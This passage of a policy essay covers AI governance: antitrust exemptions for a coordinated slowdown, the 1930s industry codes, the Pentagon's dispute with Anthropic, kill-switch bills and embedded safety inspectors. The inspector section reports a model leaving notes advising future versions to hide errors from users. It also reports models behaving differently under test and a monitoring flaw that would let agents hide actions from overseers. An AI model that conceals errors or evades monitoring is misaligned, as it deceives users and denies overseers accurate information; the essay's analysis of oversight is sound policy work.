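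Amodei and Lehane could both be right. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models without an antitrust exemption. Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to defend under current law.

Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that incumbents would gain both from rules that burden new competitors and from permission to coordinate. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he would be deeply sceptical of any request for an exemption. His argument is strong against a broad exemption for the four or five leading companies, but weaker against one that lets developers of any size warn each other about dangerous flaws.

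Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one. By 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

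Two former officials also saw no need for special treatment. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division at the time, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety anyway. His answer doesn't settle the hardest case, which is whether a joint limit on training counts as legitimate. Felstead argues that, despite such assurances, a company's lawyers will still worry about years of litigation, even over cooperation that courts would probably uphold.

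*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects anonymous answers to this question from a group of antitrust experts. Hardly any of them wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One expert noted that many industries had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers arguably rules that out and officials might start weighing other political aims too. This expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw it more easily when the technology changes. That flexibility also makes guidance less reliable for a company planning several years ahead.

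Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. However, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models. It would help developers warn one another but would not allow them to slow down together. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill.

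### A friendly word from an official

Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), an official's private encouragement would not give developers immunity from antitrust law. In 1935 and 1936, large oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices up. They argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and gone along with them. The Court replied that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the purchases or "tacitly approved" them, because Congress had laid down a procedure for getting permission and the companies had not followed it.

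Suppose a member of the Super Intelligence Force tells four developers over lunch that he would be glad to see them all slow down. A federal prosecutor might then be reluctant to charge them if they did. But the official can't bind a state attorney general, a judge, a private plaintiff or his own successor. With no written record, the companies might not be able to prove what he asked for. Informal approval also protects the public poorly, because nobody can check whether the official meant a two-month delay for testing or an indefinite agreement not to compete.

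### The industry codes of 1933 to 1935

The oil companies had failed to follow the procedure set by the National Industrial Recovery Act, the largest American experiment with government-approved cartels. When Congress passed the Act in 1933, prices had fallen by about a quarter in four years, and many business leaders and officials blamed excessive competition. Under the Act, a trade association drafted a "code of fair competition" for its industry and negotiated it with the National Recovery Administration, and President Roosevelt approved it. The code then bound every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Companies that complied were exempt from antitrust law. In return, they had to accept minimum wages, limits on working hours and their workers' right to bargain collectively.

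The government approved more than 500 codes in less than two years. Many prohibited sales below "cost", which let an industry set a minimum price. Others made companies file their prices where competitors could see them, which made it easy to catch a company that undercut the rest. The cotton textile code limited each mill's machines to two 40-hour shifts a week, and some codes restricted new capacity. Committees drawn mostly from the industry ran the codes day to day. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies were using codes against smaller ones.

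In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004), the economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated that prices in 19 industries averaged 23% higher than they would otherwise have been. In their model, Roosevelt's cartel and labour policies explain about 60% of the gap in the later 1930s between output and its earlier trend. The 60% figure covers later policies as well as the codes, and the damage in the model comes mainly from letting industries collude only if they paid high wages.

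Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion about output in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012). Interest rates were near zero, and people were putting off spending because they expected prices to keep falling. He argued that the codes encouraged spending by pushing prices up, which made people expect inflation. The dispute is mostly about the whole economy during a depression, and Eggertsson doesn't claim that cartels raise output in ordinary times. AI developers in 2026 don't face conditions like those, so his defence of the codes doesn't apply to a pacing agreement.

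The National Recovery Administration's industry codes support the fear that government will shelter a cartel. Companies wrote the first drafts, knew more than the officials and largely policed themselves. Permission to coordinate was also hard to withdraw. The agency turned against price fixing in June 1934, but it had already approved most of the important codes and left them largely alone. The codes ended only when the Supreme Court struck down the system in *Schechter Poultry* (1935), partly because Congress had handed over lawmaking power without clear standards.

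A modern agency would have some advantages. It would supervise one industry with a handful of leading companies, not hundreds of industries, and its stated purpose would be safety rather than higher prices. But a small agency may still depend heavily on the companies for information.

### When does the state really supervise?

American states also restrict competition, for example by licensing doctors, and federal antitrust law generally leaves them free to do so. Companies began to claim the same freedom for private restraints that a state had merely permitted. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a California law under which wine producers set prices and the state enforced them without checking whether they were reasonable. The Court held that such a scheme is exempt from antitrust law only if the state clearly states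 its policy of restricting competition and actively supervises the restriction. California had stated its policy but hadn't supervised the prices, and the Court ruled that a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" couldn't protect private price fixing.

The Court applied the test to a public body in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening in shopping centres, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and others to stop. The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market needs active supervision even if it is an agency under state law. The supervisor can't be a competitor, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must exercise that power by reviewing the substance of those decisions.

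In *FTC v. Ticor* (1992), title insurance companies had proposed fees that took effect unless state officials objected. The Supreme Court refused to treat the officials' silence as supervision.

These rules apply to state governments, so they wouldn't govern a federal pacing programme. They would apply directly if California or New York tried to run one. They are also a good guide for Congress, because the Court developed them to distinguish a government's own policy from a private cartel with official approval.

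### Conditions for acceptable coordination

Five conditions follow from this history.

1. **Officials set the limit.** Companies may supply evidence, but an official who doesn't compete with them must decide where the limit lies and be able to change it. In the duopoly example, companies left to themselves chose the most profitable output whatever the harm to others.
2. **Competitors don't exchange commercial plans.** Under the 1930s codes, price filing helped companies to catch members that undercut the rest. Release dates and training budgets could serve the same purpose in AI.
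3. **Entrants can join on equal terms.** Existing members must have no vote on admission, and the tests must not cost so much that only large companies can afford them.
4. **Officials publish the records.** Outsiders need to see who proposed a limit, what evidence supported it and why officials accepted it. Officials can hold back details that would help an attacker.
5. **The permission expires.** Officials should have to justify a renewal with new evidence, because companies that profit from a restriction will defend it.

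The last condition calls for a much shorter term than the five years in section 708. Felstead cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the tasks would be eight times as long after one year and more than 30,000 times as long after five, so a threshold that made sense at the start of a five-year term would almost certainly be useless by the end.

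### A sample checkpoint agreement

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, four developers want to control models that are good at hacking. They propose a test on 100 simulated company networks. A model reaches the checkpoint if it breaks into more than 20 of them without human help. Its developer must then stop training it and keep it off the market until the developer can show that the model attacks targets outside its instructions in fewer than one run in 1,000.

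| Term | The developers' draft | A version that meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | A committee of the four developers | A federal testing centre, after hearing developers and outside experts |
| What happens after a failure | The developer tells the other three and gives its new release date | The developer tells the centre, which passes on only the technical danger |
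| Who else must stop | All four, until the developer has fixed its model | Only developers whose own models reach the checkpoint |
| Newcomers | The four vote on each application | Any developer may join, and the centre pays for the tests |
| Records | Confidential | The centre publishes its reasons and results, without attack methods |
| Duration | Until the four agree to end it | One year, renewable after a public review |

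Suppose developer A's new model breaks into 31 networks. A stops training it and tells the centre. B's model has broken into only 12, so B carries on. The centre warns B about this kind of attack but doesn't tell it when A hopes to resume training. If A fixes its model in six weeks, it can resume at once, even if C is still working on the same problem. Each company therefore still gains by solving the safety problem before its competitors. Under the developers' draft, it would gain much less, because all four companies would be waiting together.

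The centre would need roughly 3,000 clean runs of the safety test before it could be reasonably confident that a model breaks its instructions less than once in 1,000 runs on average. A model with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 runs without a violation. At $200 a run, the test would cost $600,000. Google would hardly notice that cost, but a new company might, so the centre should pay.

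The acceptable version slows development less than the developers' draft does. B may go as fast as it likes until its own model reaches the checkpoint, so the agreement wouldn't give researchers the general delay that Amodei wants. A mandatory rule, for which elected officials would have to take responsibility, would be a better way to limit the whole industry's speed.

Even this version would need legal protection. A favourable business review letter would reassure the four developers that the Justice Department did not intend to challenge the agreement, but subscribers could still sue them. Section 708 would give them a defence in court if the president approved the agreement, and a narrow new statute could do so without stretching the meaning of national defence. The supervision would also have to be real, and the very small American testing centre may be unable to provide it. If its staff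 couldn't run the tests themselves, they might accept the threshold of 20 networks that the developers had suggested.

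## How can oversight give government too much power over developers?

Supervision works only if officials can say no to a developer, but that power also lets them ask for something in return for approval. Government can capture developers even without a safety regulator, because officials already have several ways to put pressure on a company.

A government is a large customer, so it can threaten to cancel a contract. If developers need a licence, an official can delay it for a month, which may cost a company more than a fine. An investigation takes up a company's money and its managers' time even if it finds nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic might hesitate to refuse the Super Intelligence Force a favour while one of its leaders is investigating them at the FTC, even if he never mentions the subpoenas. Public threats take even less effort, since customers and investors may leave before anyone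 acts on the threats.

When a government owns part of a company, officials can influence it as shareholders. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, two weeks after President Trump publicly called for its chief executive to resign. A government that owned part of one AI developer would also have a financial reason to be strict with its competitors.

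Officials can sometimes stop a model without a law written for that purpose, as when they used export controls against Anthropic's Fable. If they don't say which law a demand is based on, the developer will struggle to challenge it.

### Where regulation turns into coercion

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how far a regulator may go in pressuring the companies it oversees. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. After a school shooting in 2018, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's, which did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Some of the NRA's insurance programmes broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo said she would be less interested in pursuing other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

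The justices unanimously held that this conduct, if it happened as the NRA described, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group, try to persuade others to avoid it, and punish real violations of the law, but they may not threaten a company with enforcement to punish or suppress somebody's views. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

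Suppose a regulator fines an AI developer $1 million for reporting an accident four days late. This is ordinary enforcement, but it becomes coercion if the regulator offers to drop the fine once the chief executive stops criticising the president, even though the violation is the same. Outsiders may never learn of the offer, because they would see only that the company paid no fine.

*Vullo* offers limited protection. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo herself didn't have to pay damages, because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. The First Amendment would also do little to stop an official from pressing a developer to build its next data centre in his home state.

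### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2025 the Defense Department was using a version of Anthropic's Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's reasons were that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

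On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

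Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

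When Anthropic lost the department as a customer, it lost an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. It feared that the wider measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least twenty times as much, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with their worries. Customers had already read Hegseth's post by the time government lawyers took a narrower position in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, the lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

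The department mainly argues that soldiers can't depend on software that might refuse a lawful order. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. A senior official also told the California court that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a limit, which would be unworkable during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, also answer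 to voters for how the country fights.

Anthropic can reply that the department had accepted both limits for two years and given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department had installed it. The company has a commercial interest in looking principled, but in this case it lost a customer over its principles, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

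### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to think Anthropic would do this, and held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. A department memo had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. She also accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

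On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department under a more broadly worded law, which covers anyone who might manipulate a technology so that it fails to work as the government needs. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

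The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

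The department had good reason to keep a model with unwanted limits out of a weapons system, including one that a contractor builds. That reason doesn't extend to a contractor's civilian payroll or to the Treasury, so the wider measures look much more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit's reading could also cover a drone maker whose software won't fly near airports, since that company is controlling what its product does too. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Even if officials seldom used the law that way, a developer that wanted military business might hesitate to refuse a request.

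### Would an AI regulator have interests of its own?

Hegseth used existing powers against Anthropic. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball warns against creating new ones for a central AI regulator. He starts from public choice economics, which treats regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with incentives of their own. On this view, nobody should assume that an agency will do what its founders intended.

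Ball worries most that a general-purpose regulator would become a "chokepoint". Lawyers and other groups with a reason to capture it could slow AI down by persuading just one agency. They might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with professionals' work. If an AI system could draft a will for $5 and a lawyer charged $200 to check it, the will would cost $205. The agency could call this a safety rule, although it would mostly protect lawyers. Ball thinks these groups have every right to make their case, but that legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

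Ball also objects that a government regulator has a monopoly, so a developer can't switch to another if the agency is slow or biased. Companies may also hide problems from an agency that could use the information against them. He proposes instead that private overseers compete and that developers could opt into them.

The chokepoint argument is strong against an agency with authority over AI in general, but weaker against one that may act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because a cheap will involves none of these. An agency's mandate can grow, and the groups Ball describes would push for that, but legislatures are open to the same pressure. His own example of a rule requiring professional review comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. Some of his practical objections suggest that an agency would have too little power. He notes that the bureau enforcing export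 controls on chips has outdated computers and too little money, despite support from both parties.

### The same power in private hands

If officials have little say over a frontier model, a few executives decide what it may do. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. The problem he described is real, even though he wanted to make the decision himself. Anthropic's limits on surveillance depend on its contracts, and a new chief executive or a bad year for the business could end them. Its competitors may set different limits, and none of these companies has to consult the people whom the government might watch.

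A company's power is still different from a government's. Amodei can refuse to sell Claude, but he can't prosecute his critics. The Pentagon could switch to OpenAI, while Anthropic has no alternative to the federal government. However, voters can replace a president but not the head of a private company, and customers have only a few frontier developers to choose from.

Congress could make some of these decisions itself by passing a law on when the government may use AI to watch Americans. The law would bind Hegseth and every supplier, so Anthropic would have less reason to fear a contract for "all lawful uses", and the department would no longer have to negotiate these limits with each company.

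### Two powers to stop a model

Anthropic's draft federal bill and the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would both let the government stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge first, and Baker Botts note that no other federal agency could suspend a model under it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in late November.

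| | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Grounds | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, hiding from monitors, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
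| Speed | As fast as the judge rules | Immediate order, which the developer must carry out |
| Appeal | To a higher court, under ordinary procedure | To the secretary within 48 hours, and to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Penalty for defying the order | Contempt of court, under ordinary procedure | Up to $20 million a day |

The two proposals would also rely on different evidence. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the judge would weigh the department's assessment of it. Baker Botts mentions no standard of proof or deadline for the ruling. Under Lieu's bill, developers would report incidents within 15 days, and the secretary could demand documents and sworn testimony. But the secretary would need only to "determine" that an incident had occurred, and could issue the order without a hearing.

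Suppose a released model begins attacking hospital networks on its own on a Saturday night. The damage is $20 million when officials find out, and it doubles every six hours. If the secretary issues an order six hours later and it works, the damage stops at $40 million. If government lawyers need a full day to gather evidence and get a temporary order from a judge, it stops at $320 million. Lieu's bill is clearly better in this case, although neither order would help if someone had already copied the model.

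Anthropic's draft works better when a danger is found before it causes harm. If testers found on a Friday that a model due for release on Monday could help someone make a biological weapon, the draft would let the Commerce Department go to court over the weekend. The homeland security secretary couldn't act until there was an incident.

Neither design clearly covers the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that Lieu's bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to outsiders, while the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Anthropic's draft doesn't seem to exclude such incidents, but officials would have had to convince a judge that an attack that did little damage foreshadowed a billion dollars in damage.

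Suppose a president wants to punish a developer whose chief executive has criticised him. Under Lieu's bill, loss of control can include a model behaving contrary to its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". An aggressive official might say that Claude's refusals at the Pentagon qualify, although Anthropic could answer that it had intended them. The secretary could order a shutdown and then rule on the company's appeal, which would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order could also cut off a particular user, such as a newspaper or a political rival's campaign, if the secretary considered that user likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

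Lieu's bill requires a proportionate order and a report to Congress, and the developer could go to court. But in the Anthropic dispute, the Defense Department reviewed its own supply chain risk designation and upheld it, as Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The D.C. Circuit, which would also hear appeals under the bill, refused to suspend the designation in April and took 200 days to decide the case.

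Because the daily penalty is capped at $20 million, a vindictive order would work best against the smaller developers that the bill covers. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would lose about $137 million a day by shutting it down, so it might defy the order and leave the attorney general to seek a court order. A company that earned $500 million a year would lose only about $1.4 million a day, so it would have to comply.

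Anthropic's draft would make such an order much harder to obtain, because officials would first have to convince a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that, having been a target itself. Yet its draft would have done little about the measures of February 2026, because officials used contracts and threats to drive away customers and did not suspend a model.

A law could combine the two designs. The secretary could stop a model immediately on narrow grounds, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. In the hospital example, the damage would still stop at $40 million. A vindictive order would cost the $50 billion company about $410 million, compared with about $27 billion over 200 days. The law would also have to prohibit a second order on the same facts. Otherwise, an official could issue a new one every three days.

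## Should inspectors work inside the companies?

A judge or a cabinet secretary can stop a dangerous model in time only if somebody has noticed the danger. Officials who test a model just before release have only a few weeks with a finished product. A resident inspector, a government official stationed permanently at a regulated company, can watch the company develop the model. An embedded evaluator, whom the company itself lets in, can do the same.

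### What can someone inside see?

Much of what matters at an AI developer happens before any customer is involved, and only someone inside the company can see it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester with only the finished model might catch it hiding an error but would struggle to find out how it had learned to. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

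Developers use powerful models internally, sometimes for months, before they release them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside account of such use. The nonprofit concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, and staff who used the most capable one guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls of enthusiastic users. Still, a test tied to a release date would have missed these models.

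Visitors can also examine security. In July and August METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

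An insider can compare what a company says in private with what it publishes. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, though its central estimate was slightly lower. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

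Warnings that managers have ignored are harder to find, because a large company produces far more documents than a few people can read. Suppose evaluators read a random 2% of a developer's internal reports. If ten reports mention a particular fault, the evaluators have an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and if fifty do, the chance is 64%. Private interviews are valuable because an employee who knows about the fault could tell the evaluators where to look. If the company chooses the documents and the interviewees, the chance of learning about the fault may fall to zero.

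### Who can make the inspector leave?

Federal regulations require a nuclear plant in the United States to give a resident inspector an office and immediate access equal to that of a regular employee. The plant also must not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The "employee-like access" that Amodei promised in September, by contrast, depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over the company.

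The table compares two kinds of public inspector with two private arrangements at AI developers. Apollo Research, in the last column, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November.

| | Nuclear resident inspector | Federal Reserve bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to a plant employee's | Any of the bank's records | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved |
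| Reports to | The nuclear regulator | The Federal Reserve | METR, which reports to the public | Apollo, which reports to the public |
| Publication | The regulator publishes inspection reports | Findings normally stay secret | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Confidentiality | The regulator withholds security details and trade secrets | Law forbids disclosure | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
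| Removal | By the regulator | By the Federal Reserve | Anthropic can withdraw its consent | The work ends after four months |

Bank examiners can demand far more than METR can, but the public usually can't read their findings or judge whether the examiners were too lenient. METR's right to publish is an advantage over the banking model.

### Bank examiners and deference

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside some of the largest American banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Afterwards its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), which drew on interviews with New York Fed staff, described examiners whose "excessive deference" to banks made them less thorough in looking for problems and less insistent on getting them fixed. It also said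 that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told Beim that they had seen the capture within three weeks of starting the job.

The New York Fed reorganised its teams in 2011 and hired specialists to work at the banks. It sent one of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, to Goldman Sachs that autumn. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her findings.

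Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on them in 2014. In one meeting, officials discuss how to question Goldman about a deal that the head of their team considered legal but "shady". One official suggests telling the bank not to "mistake our inquisitiveness" for criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such deals. The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute, but they illustrate a problem with any resident inspector, who needs information every week and so has a reason not to annoy the people who supply it.

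Segarra lost her lawsuit, but no court decided whose account was right. The law protected only examiners who reported violations of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance on conflicts of interest was neither.

After the recordings came out, the Fed's board in Washington began reviewing whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior officials. It had been taking over more decisions about the largest banks since 2010. In 2016 it extended the one-year cooling-off period for senior examiners to more of their colleagues.

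When its teams changed in the 2011 reorganisation, the New York Fed lost much of what its staff knew about JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office. Trades by that office lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. The Fed's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had recognised risks in the office years earlier but had never carried out the examinations it planned.

Examiners may also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's own review.

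Close supervision seems to help on the whole. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Fed district, which get extra attention, with similar banks that are not among the largest in theirs. The closely supervised banks made lower-risk loans and earned no less. The three economists worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer, but the comparison is sensible.

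### Nuclear inspectors and the seven-year limit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It normally has at least two inspectors at each site. An inspector may stay at one plant for at most seven years and may not own shares in the companies the agency regulates.

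In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognised how serious they were or fully passed them on.

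The NRC had also considered making the plant shut down early for an inspection, but agreed to let it run a few weeks longer. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. Senior staff at headquarters had made it, so a stricter rotation rule for resident inspectors wouldn't have changed the outcome.

There is little direct evidence on whether the seven-year limit keeps inspectors independent, because it applies at every plant and leaves researchers no group of longer-serving inspectors to compare with the rest. The best evidence comes from inspectors who visit factories. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah studied government inspections of medical device plants in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). Bad results helped predict later product recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but less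 so when the same investigator kept returning. Complacency could explain this without favouritism. If it sets in after a few visits, seven years of daily contact may be too long.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged

Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner on 18 September, six days after Amodei's promise. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The American Conservative misstates this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years.

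Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to an AFP report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers too. Neither article gives the fee.

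On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers argued in a public letter that an independent evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture has difficulty meeting the second condition because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Its evaluators would have a reason to be lenient with a product their colleagues sell.

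METR's arrangement is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, with company computers and office space, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

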